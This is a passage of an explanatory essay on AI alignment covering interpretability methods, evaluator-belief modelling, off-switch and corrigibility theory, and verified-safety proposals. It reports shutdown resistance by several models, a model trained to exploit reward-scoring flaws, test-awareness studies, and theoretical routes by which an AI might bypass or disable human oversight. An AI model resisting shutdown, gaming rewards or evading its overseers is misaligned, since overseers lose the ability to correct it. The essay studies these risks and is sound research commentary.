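FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many texts. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The practice summaries brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

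The texts have already helped explain odd behaviour in models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply in the original language. In another test, AI investigators had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and with the autoencoder the investigators could discover this without seeing the training data. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the underlying motive, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only particular habits that followed from it.

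The texts also contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that does not appear in it. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are also more likely to be true.

### What does a good reconstruction show?

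A score of 0.7 does not mean that 30% of what the model represents cannot be put into words. The verbaliser may describe the internal states poorly, the reconstructor may miss information in the text, or 500 tokens may be too few. The score was also still rising with more training, so at least part of the shortfall was not due to the limits of language.

The score also weights information by its variance rather than its importance. Suppose the hospital AI's activations have two independent parts. One tracks the patient's medical condition and has a variance of 98, and the other tracks whether the patient wants an operation and has a variance of 2. A text that describes only the condition can score 0.98, and one that describes only the patient's wishes at most 0.02. The second text would be much more useful to anyone who wanted to respect those wishes.

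A text can also score highly without meaning what it seems to mean, because the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the text became gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the later versions by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably not relying on the exact wording.

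But reconstruction alone cannot detect whether the verbaliser has reversed a meaning. If the verbaliser always swapped "wanted" and "unwanted" when describing operations, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, the reconstruction would be perfect and the French translation would preserve the mistake. The practice summaries make this unlikely. De Blanc's procedure had the same weakness, since it could swap "engraved" and "not engraved" without lowering its score.

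Changing the text and watching what the model does is a better test. In one experiment, the system prompt promised Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbaliser's text to say "penalty" instead of "reward", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. If the verbaliser had used the two words with their meanings swapped, editing the text to promise a reward would have had this effect instead. A similar edit changed a poem's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but only about half the time.

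### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no labels, and no second model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect that a small change in an activation has on the words the model will produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how the final layer responds to small changes in layer ℓ, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

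J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

The averaging removes effects specific to one context. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and applies the model's usual last step for choosing a word. This gives a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model say.

For example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

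The part of an activation that the lens can read accounts for at most 10% of the variance but has a large effect on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues represented each unspoken concept, such as "spider", by averaging activations, then split the representation into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part explained about 10–15% of the variance in these representations. Swapping it changed 61% of answers as expected, while swapping the rest changed only 28%. An autoencoder could therefore have a high reconstruction score and still miss most of what matters for a piece of reasoning.

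A list of single words describes a situation poorly. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens also does not show how concepts relate. If the hospital AI's list contained "nurse", "patient", "refuse" and "operation", the staff would not know who had refused what.

Some of the model's processing also bypasses the readable part. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who relied on the lens could correctly predict what the model would say about the language and still be wrong about which language it would write. Similarly, what the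 hospital AI reports about a patient's wishes might differ from what its treatment plan depends on.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

These methods describe an AI's states but do not identify which states people prefer. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré address this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In an early experiment they discuss, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the AI knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could treat their approval as a reason to grasp balls rather than to appear to grasp them.

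In Lang and Forré's model, features are the properties that matter to the evaluator. For a course of events ξ, the list λ(ξ) gives the actual strength of each feature. The list ε(o) gives the strengths that the person believes in after making observation o. If r lists how much the person values each feature, then

value of ξ = λ(ξ)·r, and feedback on o = ε(o)·r.

Suppose the hospital staff care about two features: how much the patient's health improves and whether the hospital respects the patient's wishes. They compare a treatment they believe to be (3, 1) with another they believe to be (1, 1), and rate the first treatment 4 points higher. The features differ by (2, 0), so 2r₁ = 4 and the weight on health, r₁, is 2. The weight on wishes, r₂, cancels out because both treatments respect the patient's wishes equally. Thousands more comparisons like this would leave r₂ just as uncertain.

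The AI then has to choose between (3, 0), which improves health more but ignores the patient's wishes, and (1, 1). The first is worth 6 and the second is worth 2 + r₂, so the right choice depends on whether r₂ is more than 4. A single comparison between (1, 1) and (1, 0) would settle it. If the staff rate (1, 1) 5 points higher than (1, 0), r₂ is 5, and the AI should respect the patient's wishes. Absolute scores on a scale with a known zero would also reveal r₂, but they would not if an unknown constant were added to every score.

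More generally, if the AI knows ε, the feedback determines the value of every possible course of events as long as each λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the lists ε(o) on which the person has given feedback. This condition is also necessary if nothing else is known about r. When the feedback consists of comparisons, the same condition applies to differences between the lists.

The evaluator does not need to be right about everything. Lang and Forré describe someone who judges code and misses a security flaw. If the person never notices any security flaw, their feedback is consistent with liking such flaws. Feedback on one more piece of code, with a flaw they do notice, is enough to determine how much weight they give such flaws, even if they still miss the first one. But this works only if the AI knows which flaws they noticed.

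### Learning values without writing down the translation

Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré suggest using the activations of a capable AI model instead. Let λ̂(ξ) be its activations for a course of events. A linear translation is a fixed table of numbers, Ψ, that converts these activations into human features:

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ).

This is a special case of the mapping τ. The value of ξ is then r·Ψλ̂(ξ), which equals (Ψᵀr)·λ̂(ξ). If Ψ exists, the AI can learn the combined weights Ψᵀr from feedback without anyone having to find Ψ itself.

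With this shortcut, the condition on feedback applies to the AI's features, which may be far more numerous than people's. If the activations vary in 5,000 independent directions, determining every weight takes at least 5,000 independent pieces of feedback, unless the researchers already know something about the weights. Two people could therefore have to judge thousands of cases even if they had only two concerns between them.

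The same table must also translate the evaluator's beliefs correctly, so that Ψε̂(o) = ε(o), where ε̂(o) is a set of activations that represents what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. To get these activations, one could prompt the AI model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier version that would miss the same things people miss. However, a prompt might change the model's output without changing its activations in the right way. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal.

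It also assumes that values are a weighted sum of features. In the four-state hospital, no weighted sum of "operation done" and "operation wanted" gives the right values. The state with neither is worth 1, and adding either one alone lowers the value to 0. A weighted sum would therefore put the state with both at −1, but its actual value is 1. A linear translation can work here only if the AI's activations also contain the combination of the two.

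### How could people check a mapping?

Withheld answers, such as the secret words, can test a mapping only where people know the answer. Where they don't, researchers can still test whether a reading changes when it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested, a question whose answer can't be observed. They compared tests with real use, pushed the activations towards or away from suspicion, and rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

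The verbaliser's texts generally changed as expected. They indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those tests the model never expressed suspicion in its own output. They indicated suspicion in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. This is good evidence that the texts track suspicion, but not that they measure how much there is, because on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they indicated less suspicion than the model openly expressed.

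Another option is to compare methods that work differently. In one case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this. Such agreement would be less reassuring for a concept that people lack, because methods that produce human words or labels could all miss it.

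Interventions could help to distinguish a translator from a simulator. Suppose a mapping is meant to report whether the diamond is in the vault, and engineers change the activations it reads so that its answer switches from "present" to "absent". If the mapping is a translator, the AI's prediction of what a scale under the pedestal would show should change too. Changing a representation of how the footage looks should not have this effect. However, somebody has to think of the scale, and a mapping could pass every such test that people devise but fail one they haven't thought of.

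All of this assumes that the AI believes something about the diamond. Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, because the models learn only to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the aim of training with the way a system achieves it. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but people still track the truth about some things. They consider it an open question whether a particular model tracks the truth.

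The usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't work well on a model. For example, one can ask someone for the probability x of a claim and pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. The person then expects to earn the most by reporting their real probability. A model cannot receive the money, and the offer may not influence its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that sufficiently meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe that predicts the right labels may satisfy the accuracy condition without showing whether the model uses the state to produce its output.

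They also want a belief-like state to be useful to the people studying the model, so a state that guides the model but that nobody can interpret or measure does not meet their standard. This standard makes sense for a theory of measurement, but such a state could still determine which patients the hospital AI operates on.

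## Does deference to people remove the need for a mapping?

If nobody can reliably read the hospital AI's concepts, the staff could make the decisions themselves without interpreting those concepts. The AI would propose an operation, wait for a yes or no, and stop when told to. It would not need a full account of what people value, because the staff would judge each case as it came up.

Such an AI would be corrigible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists what Nate Soares and colleagues asked of such a system in 2015. It should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

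Deference makes the mapping problem smaller but does not remove it. The people the AI defers to still have to understand a proposal well enough to judge it, and the AI still has to recognise that they have answered.

### Why an uncertain AI would let people decide

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being turned off. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Assistance games are meant to remove this reason by changing the goal. In an assistance game, a person and an AI both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities based on what the person does.

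*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very simple case. An AI is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off.

A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the AI can get at most max(E[U], 0) on average. Waiting is never worse, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The AI leaves the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information about U that it lacks.

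For example, suppose that an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A perfect judge would allow only the good action, so deferring to one is worth 0.6. If the person judges correctly with probability q, deferring is worth

0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4,

which beats acting only when q is more than 0.6. Someone who approves everything is right 60% of the time, so asking them is worth exactly as much as not asking.

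An AI that is already certain of U gains nothing by asking, and it loses something if the person might get the answer wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

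Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The AI therefore has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when people's decisions closely follow the real value of the action. But an AI with too little confidence is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible.

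### When people cannot follow the plan

The theorem assumes that the person knows U. But U depends on what the plan would do, so people can know exactly what they value and still not know U. Suppose the hospital AI describes a plan in terms of states that nobody on the staff has a word for. The staff have to judge the plan by the parts they recognise, and perhaps they are right 55% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.15, so the AI does better by acting without asking. If the staff refuse everything they don't understand, they are right only 40% of the time and deferring is worth nothing, which gives the AI an even stronger reason to bypass them.

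*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even with a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, someone wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows which operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which one the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

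| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI then acts without asking the person half the time, even though it shares their goal completely.

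Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. But they also construct games in which allowing the AI one extra message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the person more information can also make the AI wait less. The best achievable payoff never falls in these cases, so waiting less isn't harmful in itself, but designers can't count on better-informed people getting more deference.

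The result about full communication also assumes that in each message the AI tells the person what it observed. An AI with its own framework needs the mapping τ to send such messages, so deference depends on the honest reporting that reporters are supposed to provide.

### What the AI has to recognise

In the off-switch game, the AI respects the switch because a person's decision to press it is evidence about U. If lightning tripped the switch, the AI would learn nothing about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI that models the person as a random part of the environment has no positive incentive to wait. The AI therefore needs to identify the person in its own framework and treat certain events as approval or correction.

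*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes how deference can fail. A person repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the AI, which has the same kind of conceptual gap as the hospital AI, represents both as the same action. Whenever it tries to perform that action, it performs the worse one. During a trial period it predicts the person's choices perfectly, because it represents only one option. Then it takes over and performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the AI will ignore every shutdown instruction without detecting any disagreement, even though those instructions were supposed to protect people from such gaps.

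Carey's main example is a simpler mistake. An AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the AI scores the −50 outcome as +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the person can gain in all the other cases. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the AI expects to do better by ignoring it.

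If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the button, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does anything else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But the protection disappears if the AI can avoid situations where the button works. Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The AI would also need to have no incentive to remove the module.

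The sign error is a specification error rather than a conceptual gap, but a separate module would help with both. A circuit that cuts the power does not depend on what the AI means by "shutdown", but whether the AI leaves the circuit alone still depends on its goals.

### How more evidence can make things worse

An AI that keeps watching people will work out what they want only if the right answer is among its hypotheses. Suppose the hospital AI has no concept of a patient's wishes and starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the staff want operations and approve 90% of proposals, or they want to avoid operations and approve 10%. In fact, they approve an operation when the patient wants it, which is 60% of the time.

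Each approval multiplies the odds that the staff want operations by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. After 60 approvals and 40 refusals, the odds are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁹ to 1. The AI is now almost certain that the staff want operations, which is false, and it attributes the 40 refusals to human error. By the logic of the off-switch game, it no longer has reason to ask.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. Their robot inferred from a person's orders how much the person valued each feature of an action. When its model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and did not prevent it from eventually learning what the person wanted.

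Missing features cause a robot to disobey some orders because no weighting of the features it has would make those orders the best choice. Suppose the hospital AI scores treatments only on health and cost, and a partial operation is exactly halfway between a full operation and none on both. If the score is a weighted sum, then for any weights, either the full operation or no operation scores at least as well as the partial one. Even if the staff order the partial operation because it is all the patient agreed to, the AI will not perform it unless the scores tie.

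Milli and colleagues also suggest a remedy in which the robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether its own model would have led it to the same actions. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. A similar check would catch the hospital AI's mistake, because its favoured hypothesis predicted about 10 refusals and there were 40. It would not catch Carey's merged actions, because the AI predicts them perfectly.

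Giving the AI more hypotheses makes such checks less reliable. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a large set may contain a wrong hypothesis that fits the data quite well, so the robot mistakes the remaining misfit for noise. More varied data reduce this risk. Earlier assistance games usually had about ten possible goals or fewer as hypotheses, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses about 10⁴⁰⁰.

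However, *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the AI's uncertainty stays within a particular set of states and actions. Considering even infinitely many reward functions would not help the hospital AI, which has only two states.

A wrong model can also make bad behaviour stable. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) compares an agent's chance of reward for an honest answer, p_H, with its chance for a sycophantic one, p_S. With a correct model, the agent settles on honesty whenever p_H is larger. With the wrong model that the paper studies, the agent is certain to settle on honesty only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. If p_H is 0.9 and p_S is 0.6, the agent may never settle on honesty, even though honesty is rewarded more often.

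### Fully updated deference

Even an AI that learns well may not keep deferring to people. Suppose it considers three accounts of human values equally likely, and satisfying one does nothing for the other two. If it acts on a guess, its expected score is 1/3. People know which account is right but are less capable, so they would score 0.7 without the AI's help. Given only these two options, the AI should let them shut it down.

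The essay *updated deference* describes a third option. The AI can watch people until it knows which account is right and then act on it without them, for a score of 1. To do that it has to stay switched on, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain. The essay calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, which is that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

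If designers limited the AI's learning so much that it could learn nothing about people's values from their behaviour, it would have no reason to defer to them. If nothing could resolve its uncertainty, it would act on an average of the remaining possibilities, which is the same as having a fixed goal.

This is a danger mainly if the AI finishes learning and is still wrong, since people would no longer need to correct it if its final conclusion were right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI might ask people about the colour, but it would have no reason to ask whether to make paperclips, since every hypothesis it considers includes them.

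Yudkowsky and other critics of assistance games want an AI to believe that its conclusion may be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including that people want to shut it down. The essay doesn't offer a design for such an AI. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not defer if it doesn't value learning or isn't certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

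### Does deference need fewer concepts?

Defenders of deference can reply that deference requires far fewer concepts than a full account of human values. To obey an order to stop, the hospital AI needs to recognise the order, but it doesn't need to know what good treatment is. This is a real advantage, and people can test in ordinary cases whether the AI recognises the order by telling it to stop and seeing if it does.

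How much deference reduces the need for a mapping depends on what people ask for. A button press is a physical event that an AI could describe in almost any framework. Soares's condition against manipulation is much more demanding, because the AI could leave the button alone but describe every plan so attractively that nobody ever pressed it. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, and that distinction depends on how people think. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's doubt that corrigibility translates easily, although a partial version might.

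Another reply is that the AI's concept of correction doesn't have to be perfect at first. A roughly corrigible AI would help people find its mistakes, including mistakes in that concept. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that training might make corrigibility a stable attractor if it rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. Systems that started close enough would then become more corrigible over time, though nobody has shown how close they would need to be. If this is right, the first mapping needs to be only good enough for people to notice the AI's errors and for the AI to register their corrections. Carey's case of merged actions fails the second condition, because people would see the AI doing the worse thing but it could not represent the instruction to stop.

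Experiments on language models suggest that some resistance to shutdown is just a misunderstanding. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Telling them to allow it reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

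These failures look more like specification errors than a conceptual gap, which rewording the instruction would not have fixed. Thorstad thinks they are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, since nothing in the experiment caused harm. That seems right, but the experiment also doesn't show that a model would recognise a correction that was harder for it to interpret than "shut down".

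### Recent formal results

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that an assistant can become impossible to correct even when it has every concept it needs. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it to go at the side or on top. Let b be the robot's probability for the right shape. If the robot assumes that the person is choosing as if working alone, a block at the side raises this to at most

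2b/(1 + b),

which is below one half whenever b is below one third. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it whatever the person does.

A better model of the person fixes this. The robot can reason that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a person who puts it at the side must want the shape that requires it there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal in games where people can signal each goal with a distinct action. The robot still needs the right shape on its list of possible shapes.

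People can also seem less reliable than they are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if people make mistakes, an AI will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. They also consider people who have to choose between options they can't rank, like Raz's legal and musical careers. Such people may choose differently on different days, and the AI would mistake this for irrationality and have less reason to defer. Letting people say that they can't compare the options avoids the problem.

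Other designs don't rely on the AI expecting to learn anything from people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with almost any goal and lets the AI refuse changes to it without penalty. The transformed goal rewards each action as if the AI had refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target, but the direct route has a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown request. The agent can take a detour to disable these requests, which reduces its reward by 1. Under the original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. Under the new goal, taking the direct route and accepting is worth 10 + δ, so the agent chooses that. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the new goal does not reduce performance before a shutdown request arrives. This partly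 answers Thorstad's complaint that solutions to the shutdown problem tend to make AI systems less useful.

The guarantee covers only changes that people send through "designated channels", and Hudson's definition takes those channels as given. An AI that revised its framework would have to identify the same channels using its new concepts. It would also wait for corrections, but might not help anyone see that it needed them.

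*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single goal with five, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Because deference comes first, the AI waits even when the person is a poor judge. In the worked example with q = 0.55, waiting yields 0.05 less than acting at once. Nayebi also proves that the probability of failure stays small if the AI learns the five goals with small enough errors. For a single decision, the proof requires the error to be small in every possible situation, so a learned goal that is nearly always accurate but badly wrong in one unfamiliar case could make the guarantee useless.

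Nayebi's AI can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes that people switch it off whenever shutdown looks better, given what they have seen and what it has told them. The AI's messages have to be true, and Nayebi defines truth using a fixed language in which every sentence corresponds to a definite set of states of the world. If an AI described those states in its own concepts, somebody would first have to supply the translation.

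## Can people state the ends in their own terms?

The hospital staff could tell the AI in advance what they want and what they forbid, and leave the methods to it, instead of deciding case by case. People often do this with one another. A patient can ask a surgeon to repair a knee without a general anaesthetic, and doesn't need to know how the repair is done. If the same arrangement worked with an AI, it would matter less which concepts the AI used to choose its methods.

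AI companies already try to state ends in people's own terms by writing principles for their systems. Researchers have also proposed proving that an AI's plans stay within stated limits, and building an AI that answers questions without pursuing ends of its own. All three approaches still need some mapping between people's concepts and the AI's.

### Written principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models. Both describe in ordinary English how the models should behave. Anthropic explains that the constitution uses words like "good" and "ethical" with their usual meanings. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to define ethics, but the result depends on what the model takes those meanings to be. In the notation of the type argument, the constitution describes u, and the model's interpretation of it has to supply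 τ.

Language models understand most instructions well, but they can also react to a word in a way that no person would. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Google's small model Gemma a range of questions and added "Give me a lack answer." The average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as a request to be brief, a harmless effect that nobody could have predicted by reading the instruction. Small changes in wording can also have large effects, as they did when researchers told Grok 4 to allow shutdown.

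Developers can test how a model applies a principle and retrain it where it goes wrong, but only in cases that people can judge. A conceptual gap is likely to do the most harm in the remaining cases.

### Proving that a plan is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of specifying safety by how much protection each would give if it worked. A specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI is at level 2 on its scale from 0 to 7. The paper calls for something closer to the standards for aircraft. In its design, a world model predicts how the AI's actions would affect the world, and a mathematical specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

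The AI that produces the plans can remain a black box, because the verifier needs only its output. This is an advantage over methods that try to read the AI's internal states. If people write the world model in their own concepts, they don't have to translate the AI's framework.

Somebody still has to connect the world model to the words in the specification. Suppose the hospital's specification requires a probability of at least 99.9% that no patient undergoes an unwanted operation. The world model may describe nerve signals, drug doses and movements of a scalpel, so something has to determine which of these states contain an unwanted operation. At level 4 of the scale, uninterpreted neural networks learn to link human concepts to physical states. Those networks are a learned version of τ, and a proof that relies on them is no more reliable than they are. At higher levels, people audit every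 part of the specification or write it by hand, which is much harder for a concept like "harm" than for a limit on a drug dose. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that Goodhart's law applies to any measurable substitute for it.

They suggest a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan that the verifier has proved safe should be safe with a probability of at least

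(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is about 37% when ε is 0.1% and about 90% when ε is 0.01%. But the formula covers only wrong predictions, not missing concepts. A world model that recorded only whether operations took place and succeeded could predict both perfectly. The verifier could then correctly prove that every operation would succeed, even if half of the patients had refused.

Modelling people is another difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving that a plan is safe whichever of these things people do. This avoids having to predict people exactly, but the wider the range, the fewer plans can be proved safe.

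The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this approach, but the programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because ordinary AI systems would probably soon have many of the same abilities. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), current director Nora Ammann adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs.

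If machines write the proofs, people have to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Ammann wants tools that help people audit both by showing edge cases and counterexamples. The programme is also looking for a "meta-ontology", a common mathematical language for many kinds of model, from differential equations to electronic circuits. Such a language could make models much easier to combine, but it would not determine which of their states count as harm.

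*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the formal grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. For example, a system might translate a hospital's rule "never operate without consent" into a formula that checks for a signature. A verifier could then prove that the hospital had satisfied the formula even if staff had pressed frightened patients to sign. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a world model together with a simplified symbolic version that people can analyse, and cites work that measures the error in such simplifications. A small error would be good evidence that the symbolic version predicts well, but people could still misunderstand what its symbols refer to.

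### An AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world, and they try to increase the intelligence while limiting the other two. People would ask the system what would happen if they did one thing or another, without telling it their ends. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating whether another AI's plan would cause harm so that people could block the plan.

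Such a system would have no reason to deceive anyone to get its way. But like the human simulator in the vault example, it could still give the answers a person would give instead of true ones. To prevent this, the designers rewrite the training data so that verified facts and people's claims have different forms. "The diamond is in the vault" and "a guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault" become separate statements, and only the second is true if the guard was fooled. Because the statements are in ordinary language, Bengio expects in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system will generalise to properties of the world it has never observed.

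That expectation depends on the mapping. The verified facts include only what people could check, so they fit two readings of "the diamond is in the vault". It could mean that the diamond is really there, or that a very careful investigator would conclude that it is. According to the summary of Bengio's talk, the design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the system may withhold what it knows, but it will not lie.

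A system that gave weight to both readings would become less confident where they disagreed. Suppose a guardrail blocks any plan with more than a 1% chance of harm, and a plan is harmful on the right reading of "harm" but harmless on a wrong one. If the system gives the right reading a weight of 50%, it estimates a 50% chance of harm and the guardrail blocks the plan. If the weight is 0.5%, the estimate is also 0.5% and the plan goes ahead. The protection therefore depends on whether the system's hypotheses include the right reading and whether that reading keeps enough weight.

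*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, announced a mathematical safety case for the design. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to an interview, Bengio now also believes the predictor could become a capable agent and keep its guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

### Can people fix the ends without fixing the means?

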